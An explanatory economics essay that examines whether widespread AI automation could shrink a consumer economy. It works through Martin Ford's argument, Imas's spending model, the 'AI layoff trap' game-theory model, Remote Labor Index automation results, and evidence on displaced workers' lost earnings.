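# Would mass layoffs by automated firms shrink a consumer economy?

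## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Most adults in a modern economy earn wages from one firm and spend them at hundreds of others. For as long as machines have replaced workers, people have asked whether automation could eliminate so many jobs that firms would run short of customers.

If a carmaker replaces all 10,000 of its employees with machines, it saves the whole wage bill and loses, at most, sales of the few cars those households would have bought from it. The rest of the lost spending falls on the supermarkets, landlords and restaurants that the workers used to pay. Economists call this a demand externality: one firm's layoffs reduce other firms' sales, and the firm doing the firing does not bear that loss. If nearly every firm does the same within a few years, the dismissed workers and their families will be most of the firms' combined customers, and each firm may lose in sales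 what it saved in wages.

Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, gave one of the earlier modern statements of the whole argument in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009). He pictured the world's mass market as a dark tunnel full of drifting lights. Each light is a consumer, its brightness is that person's purchasing power, and the panels on the tunnel walls are businesses. When a light touches a panel and buys something, it dims a little, and the lights of that firm's employees brighten. Ford then supposes that machines take over perhaps 40% or half of ordinary jobs and that the people who held them cannot find others. In this scenario, the first firms to automate cut their costs and lose almost no sales, and some sell more because they can lower their prices. As nearly all firms follow, customers disappear, and firms that have already spent their money on machines can cut costs only by dismissing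 more of their remaining workers. Sales fall again, and eventually the owners lose their wealth too.

Ford argues that rich owners cannot replace the lost customers. His example is someone with an hour to sell $50 phones, who would do better with a thousand ordinary people than with Bill Gates and Warren Buffett. This is right about phones, but it doesn't show what would happen to total spending, since a billionaire who needs only one phone can still commission a house or a laboratory. Ford himself grants that yachts and Ferraris would go on selling.

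Ford also cites a precedent, the slave economy of the American South, which concentrated wealth in few hands and yet lasted for over two centuries. He argues that it lasted because planters sold their cotton to Europe and the Northern states and had little need of local customers, whereas a world market has no outside buyers. The comparison is loose, because war and blockade struck the South together, so nobody can tell what isolation alone would have done. But the point about exports is sound for any single country that automates before its neighbours, which could still sell to them.

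The question has returned with the present generation of AI. In *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, Robert Reich (2026), a former US labor secretary, asks AI companies where their buyers will come from if AI erodes middle-class incomes. He writes that people in the industry have no answer for him. He assumes that the owners who gain will not make up the lost spending, which is one of the points in dispute.

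### Five premises

The argument has five premises.

1. Machines can do most jobs for less than workers cost.
2. Each firm gains by switching to machines, whatever other firms do.
3. Displaced workers do not regain comparable incomes, either from new jobs or from government transfers.
4. The people who receive the saved wages do not spend them.
5. Neither lower interest rates nor public spending fills the gap.

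If all five premises hold, output falls and stays down. The conclusion fails if any one of them is entirely false, but most can be partly true. For example, if displaced workers recovered half of their lost wages (an income replacement rate of 50%), spending would still fall, but by less.

*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, by the economist Alex Imas, uses a parable to show how much depends on displaced workers finding other work. On an island of 100 workers and 10 owners, everybody lives on fish and coconuts. Someone invents nets that fish by themselves. The fishermen move to the coconut groves and still earn wages, fish becomes cheap and output rises. Then someone invents a machine that harvests coconuts, and the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so the island sells 200 units a day although its machines could produce 10,000. Economists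 call this satiation, meaning that a buyer wants little more of a good however cheap it becomes. If the owners also wanted boats, houses and concerts, some of the idle machines would be used, and perhaps some of the idle workers would be hired.

### How lost wages could become lost output

Firms pay wages and profits to households, households spend the money on what firms sell, and the revenue pays the next round of wages and profits. Economists call this loop the circular flow of income. Aggregate demand is total spending on an economy's output by households, firms, government and foreigners. Potential output is what the economy could produce with its workers and machines fully used. Automation raises potential output. The fear is that aggregate demand will not keep up, so firms will leave some of their new capacity idle.

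Household consumption is the largest part of demand, about 70% of GDP by Ford's figure. In the same comment he excludes what machines consume, arguing that the steel General Motors buys enters GDP only when somebody buys the car. He is right about steel, which is an intermediate input. But national accounts count a firm's purchase of a new machine or building as investment, so a firm that builds a data centre adds to aggregate demand even in a year when households buy nothing extra.

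Two more quantities decide how far a loss of wages reduces spending. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work; the rest, the capital share, goes to owners. The marginal propensity to consume, or MPC, is the part of an extra dollar of income that a household spends. Imas combines them in a small numerical economy with an output of 100. The labour share is 60%, so workers receive 60 and owners 40. Workers have an MPC of 0.90 and owners, who already have most of what they want, an MPC of 0.20. Out of an extra dollar of national income, households therefore spend

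0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.62, or 62 cents.

Households also spend a baseline of 38, whatever their income. Total spending is 38 plus 62% of 100, or 100, which matches output.

Suppose households cut their baseline purchases by one dollar. Somebody's income drops by a dollar, so they spend 62 cents less. Those 62 cents were income to somebody else, who spends 38 cents less, and so on in shrinking rounds. The total loss is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.62), or about $2.63. The ratio of the total change in spending to the initial change is called the multiplier. By the same logic, output in this economy always equals baseline purchases divided by one minus the average MPC.

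Now let machines take over most of the work. In Imas's example the labour share drops to 5% and prices fall by 30%. Because people want only so much of the cheaper goods, baseline purchases rise just from 38 to 40. The average MPC becomes

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.235,

and output settles at 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52. The economy has shrunk by nearly half while its capacity to produce has grown. The owners as a group still come out ahead on these figures, with an income of about 50 where they had 40, while the workers' income goes from 60 to less than 3. Ford's ending, in which the rich go down with everyone else, does not follow from this model, and owners would have less reason to stop the process than he supposes.

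The result depends on how much people spend. If owners, like workers, spent 90 cents of each extra dollar, moving income from workers to owners would change nothing. And if lower prices led households to double their baseline purchases to about 77, output would stay at 100. Ford doubts that cheaper goods would have so large an effect. In *Response to Robin Hanson*, a reply to an economist who had criticised his book, he wrote that even if shopping at Wal-Mart were free, many low-paid workers would still struggle to pay for housing and health care. His objection is fair if machines lower the price of household goods but not rents, and weaker if they can also build houses and diagnose illness.

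Imas's example leaves out investment, so whatever owners do not spend drops out of the economy. In practice their savings go into banks, bonds and shares, which pushes interest rates down and makes it cheaper for firms to build. A central bank can prevent the slump if it can bring rates down to the natural rate of interest, which is the real (after-inflation) rate at which total spending equals potential output. It cannot do this if the natural rate is too far below zero, because a central bank gains little by cutting its own rate much below zero, a limit economists call the zero lower bound. Output then falls until people save no more than firms will invest. A government could still borrow the idle savings and spend them. Thrifty owners alone therefore do not produce a lasting slump, which is why the argument needs its fifth premise.

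### Four possible outcomes

A loss of wages on this scale could end in several ways, which popular accounts tend not to distinguish. In a crash, output drops suddenly as firms fail and lenders cut back, but the severity of the first year is a poor guide to conditions in the tenth. An ordinary recession is a fall in demand that reverses, because firms rehire once sales recover. Workers replaced by cheaper machines cannot count on being rehired, because a firm whose sales recover can use its machines more.

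In this argument, managed decline means a lasting fall in output or mass consumption that governments or owners slow and steer but do not reverse. For example, they might pay benefits that keep shops open but are too small to restore people's earlier level of consumption.

The remaining possibility is growth that leaves many people without income. Owners, firms and governments together buy enough to keep output rising, but people who lived on wages get little of it. Imas thinks growth is more likely than contraction, which he believes would require the labour share to fall by a lot, owners to run out of things to want, and governments not to intervene. How far the share would have to fall depends on how much more people buy when prices drop. By his own numbers, though, a small fall could be enough. If baseline purchases rise only from 38 to 40, output shrinks once the labour share drops from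 60% to below about 57%. He adds that even if output grows, welfare could suffer badly, and that GDP figures would be the wrong place to look for the damage. This outcome can overlap with managed decline, because mass consumption can shrink for years while total output grows, and a government can slow that shrinkage without ending it.

Economists have no settled definition of managed decline. Business writers use the phrase for winding down a product or an industry at the lowest cost, and climate campaigners use it for a planned end to oil and gas extraction. In British politics, it is associated with Liverpool. After riots in the city's Toxteth district in July 1981, ministers argued over how much money to send there. Michael Heseltine, the environment secretary, wanted funds for regeneration. The chancellor, Sir Geoffrey Howe, wrote to the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, that "the option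 of managed decline is one which we should not forget altogether", as BBC News' *Toxteth riots* reported when the National Archives released the files. He thought heavy spending on the city might amount to making water flow uphill, and he warned Thatcher not to use the term "managed decline" even in private. The document is one page long, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's archive record *Merseyside*, and it became public only in 2011.

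Howe later denied that he had advocated this. He told BBC News that he had only wanted to protect the money available for other places, and that the aim was to manage Liverpool's decline until the government could reverse it. Heseltine said the idea never gained any support. The idea was already around before 1981. Thatcher remembered a senior civil servant in the 1970s who thought the most Britain could hope for was an orderly management of decline.

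In both Howe's minute and the automation case, a government could spend more, but a minister doubts that recovery is worth the money. The cases differ in scale. Howe could suggest the West Midlands as a better place to spend the money, but a government facing a fall in wages across the whole economy has no such region to choose.

### How much work machines can already do

Machines cannot yet do most jobs for less than people, so this premise is best treated as a hypothesis, and the argument is about what would follow if it became true. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives one measure of how far off that is. It tests AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Each project comes with a written brief, the files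 needed for the work and a professional's finished version. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators decide whether the agent's version is at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate, and in October 2025 the best agent reached 2.5%.

By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, for Anthropic's model Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The agents used better models and had a better setup: up to 24 hours for each project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft and returned it for revision. Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, reached 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was at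 20.8%.

The hypothesis requires the machine to be cheaper than a person as well as able to do the work. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 for each project. If it had spent the full amount every time and succeeded on 15.8% of projects, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, against an average of $633 for the human version. At a success rate of 41.3%, each would have cost about $363. These estimates are high, because the centre set the limit so that most projects would finish below it. But they leave out the cost of separating the good results from the bad, which people still have to do. When the centre tried an automated judge on two recent models, the judge passed two to three times as many projects as the human evaluators did.

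The index also covers only some kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical labour, projects that require dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear. Their projects fall into 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork, and each begins with a complete brief, whereas many employees spend much of their day finding out what somebody wants. Matching professionals on 41.3% of these projects is therefore very different from being able to do 41.3% of jobs. But in only thirteen months, agents went from failing nearly all of a broad sample of paid computer work to matching professionals on two-fifths of it, and a firm can start replacing people before agents can do the rest.

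## Why each firm would fire workers even if all firms lose

The argument's second premise is that a firm gains by switching to machines, whatever other firms do. People who doubt this often cite Henry Ford. In January 1914 the Ford Motor Company raised the minimum pay of most of its workers from about $2.34 a day to $5 and cut their workday from nine hours to eight. Many people believe he did this so that his workers could buy his cars. If a firm could profit this way, every firm would have a selfish reason to keep paying wages.

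### What Henry Ford gained from higher pay

The explanation that Ford raised wages so its workers could buy its cars doesn't fit the numbers. *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (Raff and Summers, 1986) reports that the company had about 14,000 workers and built 248,307 cars in 1913. Cafe Hayek (2013), an economics blog, calculates that if every worker had bought a new Model T in 1914, sales would have been only 5.7% higher. The company expected the raise to cost $10 million that year, or about $714 per worker, and a Model T sold for $550, so the raise would have cost more than these sales brought in even if the cars had cost nothing to build. In practice, many workers spent the money on better housing or on their children. The labour economist Harley Shaiken, cited by the radio station WFAE in *The Middle Class Took Off 100 Years Ago ... Thanks To Henry Ford?* (2014), regards the extra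 car sales as a welcome by-product and not the main motive.

The company's real difficulty was keeping its workers. Its engineers had split production into tasks that a newcomer could learn in minutes, and the work was monotonous and exhausting. In 1913 the company had to hire 50,448 men to maintain an average workforce of 13,623, an annual turnover of 370%. On a typical day a tenth of the workforce was absent. After the raise, turnover fell to 54% in 1914 and 16% in 1915, and by October 1914 absence had fallen to 2.5%. So many people wanted the jobs that police turned a fire hose on a crowd of 12,000 outside the plant on a freezing January morning. Profits rose by about half between 1913 and 1915, to $40.3 million.

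Economists use the term efficiency wage for pay above the going rate that makes workers productive enough to cover its cost. Raff and Summers think Ford's raise broadly fits this description, but they show that lower turnover alone could not have paid for it. They put the cost of breaking in a new worker at about $30, so the company saved about 16 cents per worker per day, or 6% of what the raise cost. Their most favourable turnover figures bring this to 19%. For the rest, they point to harder work and better morale. One production foreman remembered that managers wanted twice as much work for twice the wages, so the foremen sped up the assembly lines. Raff and Summers also suspect that the company was sharing its large profits with workers who could have disrupted a tightly linked production line. In *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford* (1988), however, Raff judged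 efficiency-wage theories implausible as an explanation, though he agreed that the company paid more than its workers could have earned elsewhere.

Under any of these explanations, the company paid well to get something from its own workers, such as effort, loyalty or freedom from strikes. Machines do not quit or strike, so a firm that can automate a job no longer has this reason to pay well for it. If every American employer had doubled wages in 1914, car sales might have risen by much more than 5.7%, but Henry Ford could set wages only at his own company.

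### A model of the layoff decision

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, work out exactly when firms will automate more than is good for them. They imagine a market with N identical firms. Each firm has L tasks, and at first one worker does each task for a wage w. Then AI becomes able to do any of the tasks at a cost c, so automating a task saves the firm

s = w − c.

Some tasks are harder to automate than others, and firms automate the easiest first. Once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, adapting AI to the next one costs kα. The higher k is, the faster this cost rises. If k = 0, every task is equally easy to automate.

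Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on what these firms sell. A dismissed worker recovers a fraction η of the lost wage (the income replacement rate) from a new job or from benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces the firms' combined sales by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

In the basic model, owners buy nothing from these firms, and other customers spend a constant amount. All the firms sell the same good, and its price adjusts so that customers buy everything on sale. Each of the N firms therefore receives an equal share, 1/N, of total spending. When one firm automates another task, the whole market loses ℓ in sales, but that firm loses only ℓ/N. The other firms lose the rest, and their loss is the demand externality.

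If ᾱ is the average share of tasks that all the firms automate, one firm's profit is

its profit before automation + L × (sα − ℓᾱ − ½kα²).

The three terms in brackets are the firm's wage savings minus the cost of the AI, its share of the market's lost sales, and the total cost of fitting AI to its tasks.

A firm that cares only about its own profit keeps automating until the saving on the next task just covers the cost of fitting AI to it plus the firm's own lost sales. At that point s = kα + ℓ/N, so it automates a share

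α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

If a single owner controlled all N firms, she would count the whole loss of sales, and would stop at

α = (s − ℓ)/k.

The firm automates everything where a formula gives more than 1 and nothing where it gives less than 0. The gap between the two choices is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, so it widens as the number of competitors grows and as each layoff removes more spending.

For example, if a worker's wage is 1 and AI does the same task for 0.3, a firm saves 0.7 by automating it. Laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost wage, so each loses 0.7 in income. Workers spend half of their income with these firms, so each layoff reduces the firms' total sales by 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. With seven firms, each loses only 0.05 in sales. If k = 1, each firm automates 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65, or 65% of its tasks, but the firms would earn the most together if each automated 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35, or 35%.

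| | No automation | Best for the firms together | Each firm's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Change in profit per task | 0 | +0.061 | +0.016 |
| Workers' total income, compared with before | 100% | 75.5% | 54.5% |

By acting separately, the firms miss out on nearly three-quarters of the extra profit they could have had. They still earn slightly more than before, so in this example only the workers end up worse off. Having fewer competitors would help a little, since two firms would each automate 52.5% of their tasks, while a very large number of firms would each automate 70%.

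Each firm makes this choice even if it knows what the others will do. The other firms' layoffs reduce its sales by an amount it cannot change, but they don't affect what it saves or loses by automating its next task. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever anyone else does. The payments company Block followed a similar pattern in February 2026, when it cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff even though its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, expected layoffs to spread. He said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would come to the same conclusion within a year. His words are weak evidence that AI caused the layoffs, since a chief executive has reasons to prefer that explanation to, say, having hired too many people.

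The wide gap between 35% and 65% requires firms that together take half of everything workers earn, which describes something like all the producers of everyday goods and services combined. A single industry is usually too small. In 1913 the Ford Motor Company sold 96% of American cars priced at $600 or less, so it had almost no rivals to share a loss of sales. Its payroll still hardly affected its sales, because workers spent most of their wages on other things, which in the model means a low λ. If workers spend only 5% of their income on cars and the other numbers stay the same, seven competing carmakers would each automate 69.5% of their tasks, and a monopoly would automate 66.5%. A cartel of carmakers would therefore automate almost as much as competing firms.

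### The prisoner's dilemma

In a harsher version of the model, the firms end up worse off than if AI had never arrived. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

Suppose there are ten firms, AI costs 0.8, so automating a task saves only 0.2, and every task is equally easy to automate (k = 0). Each layoff still removes 0.35 of sales. A firm that automates alone saves 0.2 per task and bears a tenth of the lost sales, 0.035, so it gains 0.165. If all ten automate, each saves 0.2 per task but loses 0.35 in sales, leaving it 0.15 worse off. The table shows the change in one firm's profit per task.

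| | The other nine keep their workers | The other nine automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its workers | 0 | −0.315 |
| This firm automates | +0.165 | −0.15 |

The firm does better by 0.165 in either column if it automates. All ten firms therefore automate, and all of them lose. A firm that refuses does worst, because it suffers from the other firms' layoffs without saving any wages.

This problem differs from what economists call a coordination failure, which the ten chief executives might hope to settle in a meeting. *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* (Cooper and John, 1988) traces coordination failures to strategic complementarity, in which the more other people do of something, the more each person gains from doing it too. Such an economy can have more than one stable state, and everyone may prefer one of them to another. Lecture slides from Reed College distinguish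 a spillover, in which other people's actions change how well off someone is, from a strategic interaction, in which they change what that person chooses to do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model has a strong spillover and no strategic interaction, so its only stable state is the bad one.

The best-known economic example of strategic complementarity is the "big push", an idea about how poor countries industrialise. The economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan proposed it in 1943. He pictured a new shoe factory in a poor region. Its workers would spend only a little of their wages on shoes, so the factory might fail alone but survive if many industries opened factories at once, because each factory's workers would buy what the others made. Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny turned this into a formal model in 1989.

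For contrast with the layoff problem, suppose a factory costs 10 to build and earns 8 if it is the only one, or 14 if every industry has one. Nobody wants to build first, since a lone factory loses 2. But anyone who expects the others to build will build too, and gain 4. A credible announcement could be enough to start everyone building. According to the Reed College slides, even a small, temporary policy can move such an economy into its better state, where it stays after the policy ends.

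Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe their model as the mirror image of the big push, in which poor countries go without factories that would be profitable if everyone built them. In their model, firms make layoffs that are profitable for each firm but hurt them all. In both cases, the wages one firm pays become revenue for others. But even a firm that trusts the others to keep their workers gains 0.165 per task by dismissing its own, so a temporary policy would work only while it lasted, and each firm would have a reason to break a promise to keep its workers. Firms that deal with each other for years can sometimes sustain a promise by threatening to punish whoever breaks it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that this would work for layoffs, because competitors can't easily see how much of its work a firm has automated, and a firm that has paid for the machines is unlikely to go back. They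 conclude that, of six policies they consider, only an automation tax removes the problem entirely while firms are still deciding how much to automate.

### Why very cheap AI removes the dilemma

The ten firms in the example lose because AI saves them little. When k = 0, universal automation leaves firms worse off than no automation only if the saving per task, s, is smaller than the lost sales per task, ℓ. With these values of λ and η, each layoff removes sales worth 35% of a wage, so the dilemma arises only if AI costs more than 65% of the wage. If AI costs 30% of the wage, universal automation saves each firm 0.7 per task and reduces its sales by 0.35. Every firm then comes out 0.35 per task ahead, although workers as a group keep only 30% of their former income.

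AI could pass through the dangerous range quickly. On the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, the cost of getting an acceptable result from AI fell from roughly 150% of the human price in July 2026 to roughly 57% in November, not counting the work of checking it.

The 65% threshold also depends on values that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas chose for illustration. The dilemma holds only if AI costs more than 1 − λ(1 − η) of the wage, where λ is the share of workers' income spent at the firms in the model and η is the share of lost income that displaced workers recover. If those firms stand for the whole consumer economy, λ should be higher than one half. Workers in Imas's example spent 90 cents of each extra dollar. With λ at 0.9, each layoff removes sales worth 63% of the wage, and the dilemma lasts until AI costs less than 37% of the wage. If displaced workers also recovered nothing,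 it would last until AI cost less than 10%.

The result also depends on k. In the first example, k = 1, so fitting AI to a firm's most difficult task costs as much as the wage for that task, which is more than the 0.7 that automating it saves. If k is 0.5, each of the seven firms automates everything, although they would do best as a group to stop at 70%. If k is 0.35 or less, even a single owner of all seven firms would dismiss every worker. The June 2026 revision of *The AI Layoff Trap* adds a warning that the gap between the two choices disappears in this case only because cooperating firms would also automate everything.

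Martin Ford's ending, in which the owners lose their wealth along with everybody else, is therefore a special case. It requires AI that is cheap enough for each firm to want but too expensive for the savings to make up for the lost sales. If AI is much cheaper than that, each firm has a stronger reason to automate, and firms would not gain by agreeing to hold back, so owners cannot be expected to stop the process out of self-interest.

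### Lower prices with the same output

In the basic model, production does not fall even when every firm loses. Each machine makes exactly as much as the worker it replaces, and the price drops until customers buy all the output. Automation lowers prices and wage income, and in the dilemma it also lowers profits.

Other customers therefore receive the goods that dismissed workers can no longer buy. In one version of the seven-firm example, the firms just break even at a price of 1 before automation, and workers and outside customers each buy half of the output. When each firm automates 65% of its tasks, the price falls to about 0.77. The outside customers spend the same amount as before, so their share of the output rises to 65%, while the workers' share falls to 35%.

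Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe the effect of excessive automation as a deadweight loss, meaning a loss to some people that is nobody else's gain. Their measure adds up profits and wages but leaves out what the outside customers gain from lower prices, so part of the loss is a transfer to those customers. The firms do lose money by failing to cooperate, as *The AI Layoff Trap* claims, but this doesn't by itself mean that society has fewer goods. Lower sales lead to idle factories only under a further assumption, such as that owners want only ten fish a day, as in Imas's parable.

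### Falling wages, new firms and better machines

Falling wages are one market force that might correct the problem. If layoffs create a surplus of job-seekers, wages should fall, which gives firms less reason to replace workers. This mechanism is central to an influential 2018 model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add it to their own model and find that it reduces automation at the workers' expense.

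Suppose the wage in the seven-firm example settles at 0.6 and AI still costs 0.3. Automating a task then saves 0.3, and each layoff reduces sales by 0.21. Each firm automates 27% of its tasks, compared with a joint optimum of 9%, so the gap narrows from 30 percentage points to 18. But workers as a group earn less than 49% of what they earned before AI, compared with 54.5% at the old wage, even though far fewer are laid off. If the wage fell to 0.31, the seven firms would stop automating and everyone would keep a job, but at less than a third of the old pay. Minimum wages and the cost of living would probably stop wages from falling that far.

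Firms can also leave or stay out of an unprofitable market, which might reduce competition enough that the remaining firms keep their workers. Suppose that workers spend their whole income with these firms and recover 30% of lost wages, that AI costs 0.8, and that k = 0. Each firm has one task, and outside customers spend 12 in total. With three or fewer firms, each bears enough of the lost sales to keep its worker. With four or more, all of them automate, and each earns 0.5 less than if all had kept their workers.

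- If it costs 1 to set up a firm, twelve firms would enter in a world without AI, and each would just recover that cost. With AI, only eight enter and all of them automate, but each of the eight still recovers its cost. Owners as a group are no worse off than before, since those who stay out lose nothing. Production falls by a third, because there are four fewer firms.
- If it costs 2.8 to set up a firm, three firms enter, keep their workers and earn 4 each. A fourth could earn 3 if nobody automated, which would be worth its while. But its arrival would make automation profitable for all four, and each would then earn 2.5. The fourth firm stays away, and the other three keep their high profits.

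The second result disappears if some tasks are harder to automate than others. Firms then automate gradually as competitors arrive, and no single newcomer sets off mass layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas tested this version with many combinations of costs and spending habits. In over 94% of the cases that met their conditions, enough firms entered for excessive automation to continue.

In the model, more productive AI makes firms automate even more, so it doesn't solve the problem by making everyone richer. If a machine produces more than the worker it replaces, a firm that automates can take customers from its competitors. But its competitors automate too, so no firm's market share changes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay where she is.

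In the example of seven firms that break even before automation, suppose that AI produces 20% more per task than a worker. Each firm then automates about 76% of its tasks instead of 65%, while the share that would maximize their combined profit stays at 35%. But total output rises by about 15%, and the price falls to about 0.64. Workers' income drops to 47% of its former level, yet it buys slightly more of what these firms sell than it did with the less productive AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure, which counts only money, understates such gains. Better AI therefore widens the gap between how much firms automate and how much would earn them the most, but this doesn't establish that people have less to consume.

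### Objections and missing evidence

Nobody has yet observed this trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for profits that fall during mass layoffs, especially in industries with many small competitors, such as customer support and software services. They say AI has not yet displaced workers on the scale the trap would require, and they present their result as a weakness in the economy rather than a present crisis. Falling profits would also be ambiguous evidence. Firms that compete closely often have to pass their savings on to customers, so profits could shrink after a wave of automation even if total spending held up.

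The economist Brian Albrecht has disputed a popular version of the same story. In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published a fictional account of a 2028 economic crisis in which AI causes layoffs, the layoffs reduce spending, and firms respond by buying more AI. Citrini wrote that this spiral had no natural brake. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Albrecht (2026) replied that prices act as a brake, because when something becomes cheaper to produce, its price drops and people buy more of it. He wrote this before Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas published, but his objections also apply to their model.

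Prices fall in the model, so all the output is sold. Lower prices don't help the firms, because workers spend the same fraction of their income with them however cheap the goods become. They would protect revenue only if cheaper goods drew in spending that now goes elsewhere. That probably happens in some industries, but the model excludes it by assumption.

Albrecht also objects that the story leaves out where the money goes. All output is somebody's income, so if workers' share of American income fell from 56% to 46%, as in Citrini's scenario, those ten percentage points would go to owners, who would spend or invest them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that rich owners spend little of any extra income on mass-market goods. They concede that in a frictionless economy lower interest rates would turn the owners' savings into other people's spending. They are developing a second, economy-wide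 model built around the case in which interest rates are already near zero.

Albrecht's point about timing is harder to answer. He observes that a hospital cannot replace its nurses in a mid-year budget review, and that about half of American workers are in fields such as health care, construction and government, which change much more slowly than software companies. In the model, every firm decides at the same time. If automation instead spread one industry at a time over several decades, the early layoffs would reduce spending while most people were still earning, and laid-off workers would have longer to find other jobs.

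Albrecht expects displaced workers to find other jobs because of comparative advantage, the principle that people have work to do even when someone else is better at everything. Suppose that AI is 100 times as good as a person at programming and 10 times as good at caring for patients. To provide as much care as a person gives in an hour, the AI must give up programming that would take a person ten hours, while the person gives up only one hour of programming. As long as there is a limit to how much AI can do at once, it makes sense to use AI for programming and people for care. Displaced workers would then have useful work, but comparative advantage doesn't determine their wages, and Albrecht accepts that these may fall. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a programmer who takes a care job at 30% of her old salary has an η of 0.3, the value at which seven firms automate nearly twice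 as much as they should.

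## Whether displaced workers recover their incomes

The argument's third premise is that displaced workers do not regain comparable incomes. This would be true even without mass unemployment if the available jobs paid much less.

### How new tasks can replace lost ones

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 model, production is a collection of tasks, each of which a firm can give to a person or a machine. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which reduces demand for workers, an effect economists call displacement. Firms also invent tasks that people do better than machines and hire people to do them, which is called reinstatement.

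Suppose an economy always has 100 tasks and spends the same amount on each. People do 60 of them, so the labour share is 60%. If machines take over ten of those, the share drops to 50%. If firms then drop ten old machine tasks and add ten new ones that need people, the share returns to 60%.

In the model, displacement encourages reinstatement, because firms have more reason to find new uses for workers when many are available. Cheaper production also helps, since customers who pay less for one thing can spend more on others. But displacement and reinstatement need not balance. The economist Philip Trammell notes in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that in this model, as in every standard model of automation, the labour share falls toward zero if automation goes far enough.

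### The lump-of-labour dispute

People who fear automation are often accused of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so that anything a machine does leaves less for people. David George, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made this charge in May 2026, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*. George points out that farm machinery eliminated about a third of American jobs in the early twentieth century, and that the workers moved to factories, offices and hospitals. After the spreadsheet arrived, he says, the country lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. The history is real, though his firm has invested billions in AI and has an interest in calming people.

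In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas recalled that around 1820 the economist David Ricardo came to believe that machines would take over the jobs of his day and leave everyone unemployed. Machines did take over those jobs, but the share of Americans of prime working age who have a job is now close to its record, set in 2000.

Someone can accept all this and still expect AI to lower workers' incomes, because the third premise concerns who will do the work, whereas the fallacy concerns how much work there is. A mechanical telephone switch could connect calls but not type, so a business that wanted more letters had to hire typists. If AI could do each new task as soon as a firm thought of it, and for less than a person would charge, new demand would create more work for AI. The economist Anton Korinek, whom Lichtenberg quotes, says labour would then become optional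 for the economy.

Present systems are not that capable, judging by the Remote Labor Index, so the dispute is about future machines. The history of less versatile machines cannot settle it. George's figures also count jobs rather than people, so they don't show whether any of the million bookkeepers became analysts or what the others earned.

### What people earn after a mass layoff

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, used government pay records to follow a 5% sample of Pennsylvania workers over time. Those who had held their jobs for years and left struggling firms in the early and mid-1980s earned on average 25% less per year in the long run than they otherwise would have. Their pay began to slip even before they left. The loss varied little by age and sex, and more by the local job market and the worker's old industry. According to a working-paper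 version of the study, even those who found jobs at similar firms lost a substantial amount.

*Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) repeats the analysis for the recession that began in December 2007. It uses records from Washington State, where employers report hours as well as pay. The sample contains 2,690 people who had at least six years with one employer and lost their jobs between 2008 and 2010, around the time the employer's workforce shrank by 30% or more. The comparison group is 13,290 people with similarly long service who stayed with the same employer until the end of 2014.

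Five years after losing their jobs, the displaced workers earned 16% less than the comparison group. In the first year, almost all of the lost income came from working fewer hours. By the fifth year, most had returned to roughly their old hours, and about 70% of the loss came from lower hourly pay.

About 70% of the displaced workers found jobs at firms that generally paid as well as their old one or better, but their own wages still fell. Lachowska and colleagues attribute more than half of the fall in hourly pay to the loss of a good match, meaning that a worker's skills or position were worth more at the old firm than elsewhere. Most occupations survived these layoffs. If AI took over a whole occupation, its skills would lose value at every firm, so the losses could be larger.

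Taken at face value, the two studies imply that long-serving workers eventually recover about 75% to 84% of their earnings, far more than the 30% in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's seven-firm example. The Washington figure is probably too high for all displaced workers, because it covers only people who earned something in the state every year. If one worker in ten never worked again and the other nine recovered 84%, the group would recover about 76%. But the comparison group lowers the figure, because people who keep one job for another seven years are luckier than most.

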